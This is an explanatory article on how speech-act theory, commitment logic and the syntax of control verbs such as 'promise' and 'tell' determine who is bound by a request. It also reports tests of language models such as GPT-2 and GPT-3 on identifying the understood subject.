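# How language models work out who is bound by an ambiguous request, promise or delegation

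## What it means for a sentence to bind someone

A request, a promise or a delegation can leave one party owing an action to another. Listeners usually work out who owes what without noticing the effort, although English sentences are less explicit about this than they seem. Speakers leave out the subjects of verbs ("ask Anna to leave early"), use "we" for groups of different sizes, and send instructions through other people. Linguists study how grammar and pronouns fill these gaps, philosophers of language study what makes an utterance a promise, and computer scientists have worked since the 1990s on formal records of who owes what to whom. AI assistants that read workplace messages and act on them now face the problem too.

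Suppose Dana, a client of a consulting firm, asks in a shared chat channel when the quarterly report will arrive. Alice, who manages the account, replies, "We'll send it once the figures are final." The firm has connected an AI assistant to the channel, with access to the report and to company email. The next morning, a notice appears that the figures are final. Alice's "we" might include the assistant, in which case it should now email the report. Or she might mean only herself and her human colleagues, and plan to read the report through before sending it herself. If the assistant wrongly assumes that it is included, Dana gets an unchecked report. If it wrongly assumes that it isn't, Dana may get nothing, because everyone in the channel can believe that somebody else has dealt with it.

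A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants are language models trained further to follow instructions. An agent is a language model that also has tools, such as a calendar or an email account. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as reasoning and calling tools in a loop. An agent that misunderstands Alice can therefore act on its mistake, for example by sending an email, where a chatbot would only give her a wrong answer.

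### Requests, promises and what they do

Philosophers call requests and promises speech acts, which are, roughly, acts that a person can perform by saying that they are performing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* includes promising and resigning but not convincing, because saying "I hereby convince you" doesn't convince anyone. The speaker also has to mean it, so someone who mumbles "I promise" while asleep hasn't promised anything.

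A sentence's force, which is what a speaker does by saying it, can change while its content stays the same. The encyclopedia's example is "You'll be more punctual in the future", which might be a prediction, a command or a threat. Similarly, "The report will be with Dana by noon" is probably a promise if Alice says it to Dana, and it puts Alice under an obligation. If Alice says it to the assistant, it is probably an instruction. If a bystander says it, it is a guess and obliges nobody. A reader therefore has to work out the force before the obligation, and grammatical form is a poor guide to force. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is grammatically a question but is nearly always used as a request.

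The standard classification of speech acts comes from Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. Requests and orders are directives, which are attempts by the speaker to get the hearer to do something. Promises are commissives, which commit the speaker to a future course of action. In both, the speaker wants the world to match the words, and they differ mainly in whether the hearer or the speaker is supposed to make that happen. Searle would have liked to merge the two classes for elegance. He considered a suggestion from two other philosophers that a request puts its hearer under an obligation, but he could not make the analysis work. A request does not necessarily oblige the hearer to act.

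*Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) sets out rules for when a request binds someone, designed for software that exchanges messages with other software. A request creates a "precommitment", a kind of draft obligation for the hearer, because one party cannot directly commit another without some relationship of authority. If the hearer says "Yes, sure", the precommitment becomes a real commitment. If the hearer refuses, or a deadline passes without a reply, it lapses. A hearer who does what was asked without answering has fulfilled it.

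Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, takes the somewhat stronger view that a directive presupposes that the hearer is already committed to doing as told. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because Singh also allows for roles that carry a general commitment to take on whatever other group members ask. A workplace assistant plausibly has such a role, since the firm installed it to do what the staff ask. If so, "please send the report" from Alice binds the assistant more or less as soon as it arrives, while the same request from Dana, who is outside the firm, may create only a draft that someone still has to accept.

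### The four parts of a commitment

In a commitment, the bound party is the person or system that owes an action, and the party owed is the person to whom they owe it. Commitment theory calls them the "debtor" and the "creditor". In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) study assistants in shared team channels. They write a commitment as c = ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩, where the agent A is the bound party, y is the party owed, and A owes y the action α once the condition φ holds.

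In the running example, a team member asks for a meeting room called Maple, and the assistant promises, "Once the agenda is final, I'll book Maple for Friday." The table lists what fills the four places for that promise, for a request that might have come before it, and for a delegation that might come after.

| Act | Bound party | Party owed | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request: Alice asks the assistant to book Maple for Friday once the agenda is final | the assistant, if it accepts or its role already obliges it | Alice | the agenda is final | book Maple for Friday |
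| Promise: the assistant tells Alice it will book Maple once the agenda is final | the assistant | Alice | the agenda is final | book Maple for Friday |
| Delegation: Bob agrees to take over the booking | Bob | Alice | the agenda is final | book Maple for Friday |

The last row uses "delegation" in Singh's technical sense, in which the role of debtor moves to someone else. In his 1999 account, the new debtor or the surrounding group makes that move, so the assistant cannot get rid of the duty merely by announcing that it is now Bob's. Office workers often use the word differently. A manager who delegates a task normally still answers for it, so there are two commitments. The assistant owes Alice a booked room, and Bob owes the assistant the booking. "Bob's on it" could describe either kind of delegation. If Bob forgets, Alice should complain to Bob under Singh's sense and to the assistant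 under the office sense.

Singh's 1999 version of the formula also has four places, but one is for the group in which the commitment arises, which supplies the norms and to which the parties can appeal in a dispute. It has no separate place for a condition like "once the agenda is final". Tang and colleagues use six places, adding a time window and the terms of release, because who may cancel a promise has to be specified separately. The condition is easy to overlook when a promise has no "once" or "if" in it. Singh's later essay *Commitments in multiagent systems* treats every commitment as conditional by default, and an unconditional one as the case where the condition is already true.

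The same essay warns against confusing the party owed with whoever benefits. If a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer, the shipper owes the merchant, and the customer is only part of the description of the action. If Alice tells the assistant to email Dana the report and it agrees, the assistant owes Alice, although Dana gets the email. Alice may also have promised Dana the report, in which case one email fulfills both the assistant's obligation to Alice and Alice's obligation to Dana. The distinction matters when plans change because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), promissory obligations are owed only to the people who received the promise. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom the encyclopedia quotes, thought a promise gives its recipient a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promised act.

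Philosophers disagree about why promises bind people. Some think that promisors have a power to bind themselves directly, and others that the obligation depends on a social convention of promising. Commitment theorists mostly avoid this question. Fornara and Colombetti treat a commitment as a public record that any onlooker can check and that does not depend on the bound party's internal state, because in a system whose programs come from many makers, nobody can inspect everyone else's beliefs and intentions. This approach suits language models because one can check whether an assistant made the booking it told Alice it would make without first deciding whether it ever intended to. Similarly, a person who promises to come to lunch without intending to come has still made a promise.

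### The performer may be someone else

So far the bound party has also been the one to carry out the action. The two can come apart, and Flores and Kremer, in *A Principled Modular Approach to Construct Flexible Conversation Protocols*, build the separation into their definition: a commitment makes one agent responsible to another for the performance of an action, whether or not the responsible agent performs it. Whoever is to carry out the action is the performer. ("Agent" in this older literature means any party that can act, including a person or a company.)

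Suppose Alice tells the assistant, "Ask Bob to send the file", and the assistant agrees. The assistant is now bound to ask Bob. If he refuses, it has still done what it agreed to do. Bob isn't bound to send the file until he agrees, unless Alice has the authority to bind him and the assistant is only passing on her instruction. If the assistant sends the file itself, it has misread the request, even though the file arrives. This could matter a good deal if Alice wanted Bob to send it because he knows which version is current.

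In "My colleague will call you", the colleague is the performer, but it is unclear who answers for the call. Searle discusses a similar sentence, "I promise that Henry will be here on Wednesday." He argues that if this is a genuine promise, it must mean that the speaker will see to it that Henry is there. He admits that he knows of no purely syntactic argument for the missing words, so the hearer supplies them by taking the utterance as a promise. Without "I promise", the sentence about the colleague might be only a prediction, or a report that the colleague has already agreed.

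The speaker might also be answering either for the colleague's taking on the duty to call or for the call itself. Singh's (2019) lecture slides, *Service-Oriented Computing*, give a commerce example of one commitment inside another, in which the buyer's payment commits the seller to ensuring that the shipper owes the buyer delivery. On that pattern, the speaker has done enough once the colleague takes on the duty to call, whereas on Searle's reading the speaker has failed if the colleague never calls. Customers waiting for a call probably assume Searle's reading, though the sentence alone does not guarantee it.

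Tang and colleagues list "A colleague will call you back" as an empty promise when a chatbot cannot pass a task to a human. They cite the principle from Fornara and Colombetti's work that one agent cannot directly commit another. Their procedure for finding promises in a chatbot's replies therefore records whether the chatbot itself or a third party is meant to keep each one.

### Sentences with one reading and sentences with several

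A sentence is determined if it has one correct reading of who acts, and open if it has two or more until context settles which is meant. "Alice ordered Bob to call Dana" is determined, because Bob is the one who is to call. "Alice promised Bob to call Dana" is also determined, but here Alice is to call. "Bob told Sam that he has to call Dana" is open, because "he" could be Bob, Sam or another man from earlier in the conversation. "We'll send it" is open too.

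The sentence with "promised" is easy to misread, but it is not ambiguous. After "ordered", "told" or "asked", the person named just before the infinitive is normally the one who acts, so a reader can often get the right answer by picking the nearest noun. With "promised", that shortcut picks Bob, but Alice is the one who is to call Dana. Searle shows the contrast by replacing "promise" with "order" in "I promise you to come on Wednesday", which changes the person who is to come from the speaker to the hearer. Linguists call these control verbs. No further facts about Alice and Bob are needed to show that a reader who has Bob calling Dana has made a mistake.

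"We'll send it" poses a different sort of problem. The words are easy, but even a perfect command of English doesn't tell the assistant whether "we" includes it. The pronoun might cover the speaker and the listener, the speaker and some colleagues, or the whole firm. On the last possibility, Singh's essay allows a corporation to enter into contracts as if it were an individual, even though it consists of many agents. If Alice spoke for the firm, then the firm owes Dana a report, but it is still unclear who will send it. Dana may not care, since she knows whom to chase, but the assistant does need to know, so the same sentence can be clear enough for one reader and not for another.

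A reader can misread a determined sentence, or guess at an open one when the context has not settled it. Such a guess can be a fault even when it is right. Better knowledge of the language helps with "promised", but with "we" the reader has to look for more context or ask. If a test marks one reading of an open sentence as correct without supplying the context that would make it so, it mostly measures whether the reader guesses as the test's author did.

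### What a reader has to work out

A reader, human or not, therefore has to establish who spoke, to whom, who is to perform the action, who is bound, and to whom they owe it. Even the speaker can be misidentified. If Alice has the assistant draft an email to Dana containing "I'll call you on Saturday", the assistant produced the words, but once Alice sends them, the promise is hers and she owes Dana the call. Tang and colleagues apply the same rule when they count promises, leaving out any text that an agent writes on a user's behalf.

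In the exchange about the quarterly report, Alice spoke to Dana, who is the party owed. The bound party is Alice or, more likely, the firm. The exchange doesn't identify the performer, but the assistant could ask Alice in one message. The assistant was not addressed and has accepted no request, though its role might still make it responsible for sending the report.

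## How grammar supplies the missing subject of an infinitive

In "Cole told Joe to call", Joe is expected to call, but in "Cole promised Joe to call", Cole is. Neither sentence states a subject for "call". English speakers supply one from the main clause, and linguists have argued since the 1960s about how they do it.

In "Cole told Joe to call", the verb "told" has a subject, Cole, and an object, Joe. "Call" needs a subject too, because somebody has to do the calling, so the listener adds a silent one, known as the understood subject and written as PRO. The listener works out who PRO refers to from another noun phrase, called the controller. After "told", the controller is the object, Joe, and the pattern is called object control. In "Cole promised Joe to call", the controller is the subject, Cole, and the pattern is called subject control.

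The understood subject is silent, but it affects the words around it. "Anna told Joe to introduce himself" is fine, but "Anna promised Joe to introduce himself" is not, because Anna is now the one being introduced and the sentence needs "herself". Landau (2024), in *Control*, a survey of six decades of research, takes such effects as evidence that the understood subject is a real part of the sentence's structure. Speakers of some languages pronounce it. In Gã, a West African language, they say something like "The children managed they buy a home."

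"Cole seems to call on Sundays" looks similar but has a different structure, which linguists call raising. Abeillé (2024) explains in *Control and raising* that a raising verb such as "seem" gives its subject no role of its own, whereas "promise" and "persuade" do. Cole's only role here is as the person who calls. This difference is why "There seems to be a problem" is good English and "There promised Joe to be a problem" is not. "Promise" also has a raising use, as in "Friday promises to be busy", where nobody has promised anything. A program that looks for commitments by searching for the word "promise" would have to exclude such sentences.

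### Choosing the nearest noun phrase

The oldest account relies on distance. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *The Grammar of English Predicate Complement Constructions*, Rosenbaum (1965) treated "to call" in "Cole told Joe to call" as what remains of a full clause. In his analysis, the sentence starts out as roughly "Cole told Joe [Joe call]", and a rule then erases the second Joe. A noun phrase can trigger the erasure only if it is identical to the erased one and nearer to it than any other noun phrase outside the embedded clause. Rosenbaum called this condition the erasure principle, and later linguists call it the minimal distance principle.

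Rosenbaum measured distance by counting branches in a tree diagram of the sentence, not words. The path from the missing subject to Joe goes up to the main verb phrase and down again, while the path to Cole goes to the top of the sentence before coming down. Choosing Joe, the nearer noun, is right for "told" but wrong for "promised". Rosenbaum listed "I promised John to bring the money" as the major exception. He doubted that one counterexample could refute a principle that worked so well elsewhere, and suspected that linguists had misunderstood the verb. In his notes he gave a few more exceptions, including "I asked of John to be allowed to go".

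The passive raises a separate difficulty. In "Joe was told by Cole to call", the nearest noun phrase to "call" is Cole, but Joe is the one who is to call. Rosenbaum discussed a similar sentence, "They were reminded by Bill to greet me", and solved the problem by ordering the rules. Erasure happens first, while "they" is still the object of "remind", and the passive rule rearranges the sentence afterwards. His version therefore handles the passive correctly, unlike the nearest-noun rule, which applies only to the finished sentence.

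### What children do with "promise"

The difference between the two versions affects how to interpret studies of children. In 1969 Carol Chomsky reported that children aged 5 to 10 regularly took sentences like "Cole promised Joe to call" to mean that Joe would call, while they understood the "told" sentences correctly. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *The Curious Case of Control*, review this work as background to their own tests of language models, some of which made the opposite mistake. According to them, Chomsky proposed that the children were choosing the nearest noun phrase. They also cite Cromer (1970) as showing how systematic the mistake is and as supporting the distance principle. A systematic mistake suggests that the children were applying a rule that works for "told" too widely, since children who were guessing would also get "told" wrong.

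In both active sentences, Joe is the nearest noun phrase and also the person being told or promised something, so a child who always picks the nearest noun will give the same answers as one who always picks the recipient. Maratsos (1974) separated the two rules by using the passive. In "Joe was told by Cole to call", the nearest-noun rule gives Cole and the recipient rule gives Joe. The children correctly chose Joe. Maratsos concluded that children rely on the roles people play in the event. This also explains the mistake with "promised", since Joe is the recipient of the promise.

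The result is strong evidence against the principle as Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme define it, in terms of closeness in the string of words. It is much weaker evidence against Rosenbaum's own principle, because a child who mentally undid the passive before measuring the distance would also answer Joe. Under either definition, children who make this mistake are treating a promise as an instruction to the listener. They may hear few sentences that would teach them otherwise. In a sample of a million sentences of web text, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found 10,435 that fitted their object-control templates and only 209 that fitted their subject-control templates, although web text differs from the speech children hear.

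### Choosing by the meaning of the verb

Other accounts start from the verb's meaning. *An Integrated Theory of Complement Control* (Sag and Pollard, 1991) explains control by semantic constraints. Roughly, the one who acts is the person influenced if the verb is one of influence, such as "persuade", and the person making the commitment if it is one of commitment, such as "promise" or "pledge". This handles "told", "promised" and the passive without measuring distance, because Joe remains the person told wherever his name appears in the sentence. It also explains why Diane is the one who will help in Landau's example "the promise that was given by Diane to Mark to give a hand", although Mark's name is nearer to the infinitive.

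Landau objects that "tell" doesn't belong with verbs of influence. One can say "What Mary did to John was force him to clean up his room", but replacing "force" with "tell" makes the sentence odd, since telling John to do something doesn't necessarily do anything to him. The objection seems right, and it fits the point that a request need not bind its hearer. It counts more against the label "influence" than against the general idea, because "tell" and "promise" still differ in who is supposed to act.

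In work from 2003 that Landau discusses, Jackendoff and Culicover break verb meanings down into basic concepts such as INTEND, OBLIGATED and REQUEST. Each concept has a designated participant, who supplies the understood subject. If "promise" contains something like OBLIGATED, then the person who is obligated is the one who acts. This idea is attractive to anyone interested in commitments, but it is hard to test. Landau charges that it is circular, because speakers have intuitions about the English word "intend" but none about a hidden concept INTEND, so a linguist could assign whichever concept gives the right subject and then present it as the explanation.

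Farkas (1988) used a looser notion of responsibility, in which a person is responsible for a situation if they intentionally bring it about. The controller is usually whichever participant in the main clause would bring about the situation in the infinitive. If Cole tells Joe to call, Joe would make the call, and if Cole promises to call, Cole would. Landau complains that Farkas never formalized responsibility. However, Farkas's approach can draw on what people know about the world as well as what a verb means, and some of the sentences below seem to need that.

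Meaning also matters when the object is missing. In "Alice asked Bob to send the report," Bob is to send it. Without Bob, "Alice asked to send the report" means that Alice wants to send it herself. But in "Alice said to send the report," someone other than Alice is to send it, and that may not be the person she spoke to. Landau imagines a father who tells his daughter Jen to quiet her noisy brothers. Jen walks into their room and announces, "Dad said to behave yourselves." The boys have to behave, although their father never addressed them.

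None of these accounts explains why the unstated participant is always the subject of the infinitive. In "Cole tried to be elected", Cole is the understood subject of "to be elected", although other people do the electing. A listener can use the main verb's meaning to choose a person from the main clause, but needs grammar to determine which role that person fills in the infinitive.

### Choosing by the structure of the sentence

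Hornstein's 1999 movement theory does without a separate understood subject. On this view, Joe in "Cole told Joe to call" starts as the subject of "call" and then moves to become the object of "told". A noun phrase cannot move past another position of the same sort, so the controller is normally the nearest noun phrase. As Landau points out, this derives the minimal distance principle from a more general law of grammar. Like that principle, the theory has trouble with "Cole promised Joe to call", where Cole is the one who is to call and so would have to move past Joe.

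Landau thinks the strongest argument for the movement theory comes from languages such as Malagasy, in which the noun phrase for the person Mary forces to sweep can appear either as the object of "force" or as the subject of "sweep". If noun phrases move, speakers who use the second order are pronouncing the phrase where it started. But Landau adds that linguists have retracted or reanalyzed several earlier reports of this pattern. In *Control is not movement*, Culicover and Jackendoff (2001) reply to Hornstein that the theory works only for a restricted part of the data, and that meaning helps determine the controller.

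In *Promise and the Theory of Control* (1991), Larson tries to defend the distance rule by taking up Rosenbaum's suggestion about "promise". He argues that the verb behaves differently because it is a dative verb, like "give". One can promise Joe a car or promise a car to Joe. Roughly, Joe has moved to the place right after the verb, and before that move Cole was the nearest candidate. This would make the major exception a regular case. But the distance rule still gives the wrong answer for verbs like "say". In "Alice said to send the report", Alice is the only person mentioned in the main clause, but someone else is to send it.

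Landau's earlier theory relies on agreement, the relation that makes a verb singular or plural to match its subject. The main subject and the understood subject are linked because both agree with the same abstract element of the main clause. A different element links the object to the understood subject. The theory explains passives of "promise" well. English speakers generally reject "Joe was promised by Cole to call" in the sense that Cole will call. Norwegian speakers likewise reject the literal equivalent of "I was promised to give me gifts" but accept that of "It was promised to give me gifts". Both sentences describe the same promise, so its meaning cannot explain the contrast. Landau adopts van Urk's explanation that the verb in the rejected sentence agrees with "I", which blocks the verb's link to the unnamed person who made the promise.

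There is good evidence that sentence structure restricts control, but Landau concludes that no purely syntactic theory can explain control, partly because such theories don't explain the choice of controller. Some of the clearest cases are sentences in which the controller changes while the main clause stays the same.

### When the controller shifts

In "Cole asked Joe to call", the understood subject of the infinitive is Joe, but in "Cole asked Joe to be allowed to call", it is Cole, who wants permission. "Promise" changes in the opposite direction. In "Cole promised Joe to call", Cole is to call, but in "Cole promised Joe to be allowed to call", Joe will have permission. Linguists call this control shift. Landau shows it with a reflexive: "She promised him to be allowed to take a picture of himself."

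A distance principle predicts that Joe is the controller in all four sentences. This is wrong for asking permission and right, more or less by luck, for promising it. A rule that assigns one controller to each verb gets both permission sentences wrong, so accounts based on verb meaning need an addition. Sag and Pollard built their theory partly to explain why "be allowed to" behaves exceptionally in passives such as "Joe was promised to be allowed to call". Jackendoff and Culicover propose that the listener reads an extra step into the infinitive, so that Cole promises Joe to get Joe permission to call. Cole is then still the one who acts on the promise. Farkas says that in such cases the controller is the person whose actions the responsible party determines. If Joe can grant permission, he determines whether Cole may call, so Cole is the controller.

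Structural theories don't predict the shift by themselves. For example, Landau's agreement theory allows a link between the understood subject and the object of "promise", but the result makes sense only if the understood subject is someone receiving permission, a requirement that comes from meaning rather than structure.

Postal noticed a simpler test in 1970, which is to turn the infinitive back into what the speaker would have said. "Cole tells Joe to call" becomes "Call", whose unspoken subject, "you", is Joe. "Cole promises Joe to call" becomes "I will call", where "I" is Cole. The test also works for the shifted sentences, where Cole would have asked, "May I call?" and promised, "You will be allowed to call." In the table, "verb class alone" means that each verb has one fixed controller, without the additions that the accounts based on meaning make.

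| Sentence | Understood subject | Nearest noun | Rosenbaum's principle | Verb class alone | Direct speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cole told Joe to call | Joe | Joe | Joe | Joe | Joe |
| Cole promised Joe to call | Cole | Joe (wrong) | Joe (wrong) | Cole | Cole |
| Joe was told by Cole to call | Joe | Cole (wrong) | Joe | Joe | Joe |
| Cole asked Joe to be allowed to call | Cole | Joe (wrong) | Joe (wrong) | Joe (wrong) | Cole |
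| Cole promised Joe to be allowed to call | Joe | Joe | Joe | Cole (wrong) | Joe |

The last column has no errors, but the comparison makes Postal's method look slightly better than it is. To reconstruct "May I call?" instead of "Will you call?", a listener must already know that Cole was asking for permission. Postal's method explains how the kind of speech act and the controller are related, but not how the listener identifies the speech act.

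Some languages mark the speech act in their grammar. Stiebels (2007) observes in *Towards a typology of complement control* that most theories of control are based on work on Germanic and Romance languages. Korean offers a useful check on these theories because its verb endings can mark a clause as, for instance, a command or a proposal. Landau reports examples in which "Inho said to Hwun" stays the same and only the ending on "swim" changes. An ending that expresses the speaker's intention means that Inho will swim, the command ending means that Hwun is to swim, and the ending for "let's" means that both are. Distance and the main verb can't explain these differences, because they stay the same. Landau judges that accounts based on speech acts give more insight into control than those based on verb meaning, though they don't easily explain details of agreement. For example, the understood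 subject in "John planned to promote himself" corresponds to an "I", yet the reflexive is "himself", not "myself".

The understood subject can also include people whom the main clause doesn't mention. In "Mary wondered whether to apply together for the grant", Mary is one of the applicants, and the reader has to infer the others from context. Matsuda's explanation is that the understood subject works like "we", which refers to a group that includes the speaker, and Landau finds this insightful. An infinitive can therefore leave open who else is to act, just as "We'll send it" does.

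Control shift also shows that the understood subject may not be the bound party. In "Cole promised Joe to be allowed to call", Joe is the understood subject and the party owed, while Cole is the bound party and must let Joe call. A system that stopped after correctly identifying the understood subject would assign the duty to Joe instead of Cole. Similarly, if Alice asks an assistant "to be allowed to send the report", the assistant should give her access or refuse, not send the report itself.

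"To be allowed to" makes the shift easy to see, but the shift can happen without it. Landau gives a Hebrew sentence that translates word for word as "He asked from her to stay". Out of context, the sentence is open in the sense used earlier. It can mean that he wanted her to stay or that he wanted her permission to stay himself. Listeners choose the first reading if he has authority over her and the second if she has authority over him.

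### An app maker begs

In November 2019, *Wired* published the headline "Email App Maker Begs Apple CEO to Get Back on the App Store". In Language Log's *Begging control* (2019), the linguist Mark Liberman says he wondered why anyone would want Tim Cook to get back on the App Store. The story made clear that Apple had removed the app and its maker wanted to return.

"Beg" usually works like "persuade", in that the person begged is the one who acts. Liberman checked a hundred examples in the Corpus of Contemporary American English and wrote that none of them showed object control. A commenter pointed out that he must have meant subject control, since the object acts in every example he quoted. Liberman still thought the headline was grammatical in its intended sense, though that reading was unlikely.

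One way to arrive at that sense is control shift without "to be allowed to", as in the Hebrew sentence. Apple decides which apps its store carries, so an app maker who begs Apple's chief executive to get back on the store is plausibly asking for permission. When "beg" has no object, its subject can already be the one who acts, as in "The app maker begged to get back on the store."

Several commenters proposed the other possibility, that the infinitive is a purpose clause meaning "in order to get back on the App Store". It would then give the maker's reason for begging, and what he is begging Cook to do would be missing from the headline. One commenter, Stephan Hurtubise, supported this reading by adding the missing request. An app maker can beg Apple's chief executive to let him back on the store, to get back on the store. The sentence is repetitive but acceptable, which suggests that the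 second infinitive serves a different function from the first.

The purpose-clause analysis is probably simpler, because it doesn't rely on an unusual use of "beg". In both analyses the app maker is the one who gets back on the store, but they differ in what Cook has been asked for. Under control shift, he has been asked for permission, which he could grant. Under the purpose reading, the sentence doesn't specify the request. Perhaps it was to review the app again, but an assistant acting for Cook would have to read the email to find out what it was.

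Knowledge of the situation helps readers here. One commenter offered a parallel sentence, "The conductor begs Emma to get back on the train", and doubted that anyone would think the conductor was the one getting back on. The headline has the same form, but readers know that Apple removes apps from its store and that passengers get off trains. One commenter read the headline as intended without noticing a problem, while another, Jerry Friedman, found it ungrammatical.

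### Do people say "promise someone to do"?

Several commenters on the post questioned the standard example of subject control, "I promised Kim to leave". Friedman said it looked "doubtful at best", and others agreed. One called the construction archaic, and another would say "I promised Kim I would leave" instead. A third quoted *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* as calling a sentence of this type "rather marginal", although Friedman wasn't sure which sentence the label referred to.

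Friedman also searched the corpus for "promise" followed by a noun or pronoun. He found 4 cases with an infinitive and 58 with "that" after a noun, and 59 with an infinitive and 785 with "that" after a pronoun, so the infinitive accounts for about 7 percent of the total. He posted these counts in a comment on Language Log, which didn't check them. He noted that he had left out sentences without "that", such as "I promised Kim I would leave", which would make the infinitive's share even smaller.

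The doubters question whether the sentence is good English, and none of them proposed that Kim is the one who leaves. "Cole promised Joe to call" can therefore still count as determined, with Cole as the only correct answer. But some native speakers avoid this form, so a wrong answer on a test that uses it may show unfamiliarity with a rare construction more than confusion about promises. The common alternative, "Cole promised Joe that he would call", sounds natural, but it replaces the silent subject with "he", which could in principle refer to either man.

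### "Promise Anna to be at the meeting"

Suppose a user types this to an assistant that can send email. Who promises, and who has to attend?

"Promise" is a command here, so its unspoken subject is the addressee, the assistant. "Promise" also takes subject control, which means that whoever promises is the one who will be at the meeting. Taken literally, then, the command is for the assistant to promise Anna that the assistant will attend. That could make sense if the meeting is a video call and the assistant takes notes, but not if people are meeting in a room.

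The person making the promise has to attend, not Anna, although the nearest-noun rule picks her. An assistant that followed the rule might write to Anna that she is expected at the meeting, treating a promise made to her as a demand on her. The sentence also can't mean "promise that Anna will be at the meeting". Rosenbaum observed that "promise" doesn't allow an infinitive whose subject is someone other than the promiser, so "I promise for you to bring money" is ungrammatical.

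The most likely meaning is that the user will attend and wants the assistant to tell Anna so. This reading follows the rule of subject control, even though the assistant writes the message and the user goes to the meeting. If the assistant writes "I'll be at the meeting" and sends it from the user's account, with the user's authority, the promise is the user's, so the same person promises and attends. In both readings the grammar ties attending to promising, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant is to speak for itself or for the user.

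A third message, in which the assistant writes in its own name "I promise that Alice will be at the meeting," would fit the instruction less well. The assistant would be taking responsibility for somebody else's attendance, as in Searle's example about Henry, and Alice might not yet have promised Anna anything. A user who wanted that message would more naturally have typed "promise Anna that I'll be there".

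The assistant's best evidence is outside the sentence: whose account it is using, whether the meeting is on the user's calendar, and whether it could attend. Many English speakers avoid following "promise" with a person and an infinitive, so the wording may be a slip, and the assistant shouldn't rely on it too heavily. It could draft "I'll be at the meeting" for the user to send under her own name, so that she can check it before Anna sees it.

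## Whether language models find the understood subject

An assistant that reads "promise Anna to be at the meeting" has to work out that the person promising is also the one who will attend. Since 2022, researchers have tested about thirty language models on sentences of this type. Nearly all of the sentences have only one correct reading, so a wrong answer is a misreading rather than an unlucky guess about an ambiguous sentence. The tests measured only how models read the sentences, not how they acted on them. An agent that misreads "promised" in an email may well do the wrong thing, but these tests did not check that.

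### Asking a model who came

The simplest test is to show a model a sentence and ask who acts. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme did this with eight models. In one prompt, they gave the sentence "Avery told Casey to come", asked who came, and told the model to answer with either "Casey" or "Avery". The correct answer is Casey, but it would be Avery if "promised" replaced "told".

They used nine verbs with object control (told, ordered, called upon, urged, asked, persuaded, convinced, forced and pushed) and two with subject control (promised and threatened). They combined these with six names and five infinitives, and tested each pair of names in both orders in case a model favoured one name. They also put the object-control verbs in the passive, as in "Casey was told by Avery to come". They left out passives of "promise" because these are too ambiguous and may not even be grammatical.

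"Who came?" is a slightly odd question, since Avery can tell Casey to come without Casey coming, but this probably made little difference because the models had to choose between two names. "Threatened" is a bigger worry, because many English speakers would probably never say "Avery threatened Casey to come", and those who do may mean that Avery used threats to make Casey come, which would be object control.

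Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme expected the models to make the same mistake as children, who treat "promised" like "told", partly because object control was about 50 times as common as subject control in their count of web text. They counted only the verbs in the experiment, nine of one type and two of the other, so the ratio isn't an estimate for English as a whole.

Only two of the eight models made the children's mistake. The models fell into three groups, and a different shortcut matches each group's answers. The table shows the answer each shortcut produces, with the nearest-noun rule for comparison.

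| Shortcut | "Avery told Casey to come" | "Casey was told by Avery to come" | "Avery promised Casey to come" | Models that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first name | wrong | right | right | GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B, GPT-J, Jurassic Jumbo |
| Take the person who was told or promised something | right | right | wrong | T5, T0 |
| Take the second name after "told" and the first after "promised" | right | wrong | right | GPT-3, Jurassic Large |
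| Take the nearest name | right | wrong | wrong | none |

The fit is only approximate. GPT-3, for example, got 78% of the active "told" sentences right, whereas its shortcut would have got them all right. Surprisingly, the four models in the first row did better on the rare construction than on the common one, so the frequency of a construction in web text is a poor guide to how a model will interpret it. Size doesn't explain the groups either. GPT-3 and Jurassic Jumbo have 175 and 178 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), yet GPT-3 scored 29 points higher on active object control.

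A second experiment put two questions with their answers before the real one: who was told to come (Casey), and who told someone to come (Avery). Both answers are plain from the sentence, so the additions gave the model no new facts, but they still changed the scores considerably. The GPT-Neo family, which includes GPT-J, and Jurassic Jumbo improved on active object control and got worse on the passive and on "promised", although Jumbo's drop on "promised" was not statistically significant. One would expect this if the additions weakened the first-name shortcut, because that shortcut had been producing correct answers to "promised" without any knowledge of promises.

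The other models reacted differently. T0 lost 20 points on active object control, while GPT-3 rose to 99%. GPT-3 also gained 15 points on subject control, but its score on the passive fell to zero because it stopped producing usable answers. For these older models, accurate extra detail helped on some sentences and did harm on others, which people who write instructions for assistants might not expect.

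### Checking the form of a later word

Asking a model who the understood subject is tests its ability to answer questions as well as its grammar. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the probability the model gives to a word whose form depends on the understood subject. *Can language models capture syntactic associations without surface cues?* (Lee and Schuster, 2022) tested two sizes of GPT-2 this way, using the word "himself". "The lawyer promised the artists to make fun of himself" is grammatical, because "himself" refers to the lawyer. "The lawyers promised the artist to make fun of himself" is not, because the understood subject is "the lawyers", which is plural. A model that finds the understood subject should give "himself" a higher probability in the first sentence.

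Each item had two grammatical sentences and one ungrammatical one. A model was correct if it gave "himself" the lowest probability in the ungrammatical sentence, so chance was 33%. On object control, the small GPT-2 scored 100% and the larger one 97%. On subject control, they scored 4% and 23%, both below chance, so the models were applying some rule that is wrong for these sentences. Their predictions depended mostly on whether the object, the nearest noun phrase, was singular. When Lee and Schuster removed the object, as in "The lawyer promised to make fun of himself", both models scored 100%.

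Alternatively, GPT-2 may have matched "himself" to the nearest noun, because the word usually refers to a noun close by, without working out who makes fun of whom. The sentences without an object can't show whether it did, because the promiser is then the nearest noun. Some of the test sentences are also doubtful English. The larger GPT-2 scored 47% with "promised" but only 3% with "guaranteed", and few people would say "The lawyer guaranteed the artist to make fun of himself". Lee and Schuster point out that some speakers reject all sentences of this type, but that those speakers should find every version about equally bad, so GPT-2 doesn't resemble them.

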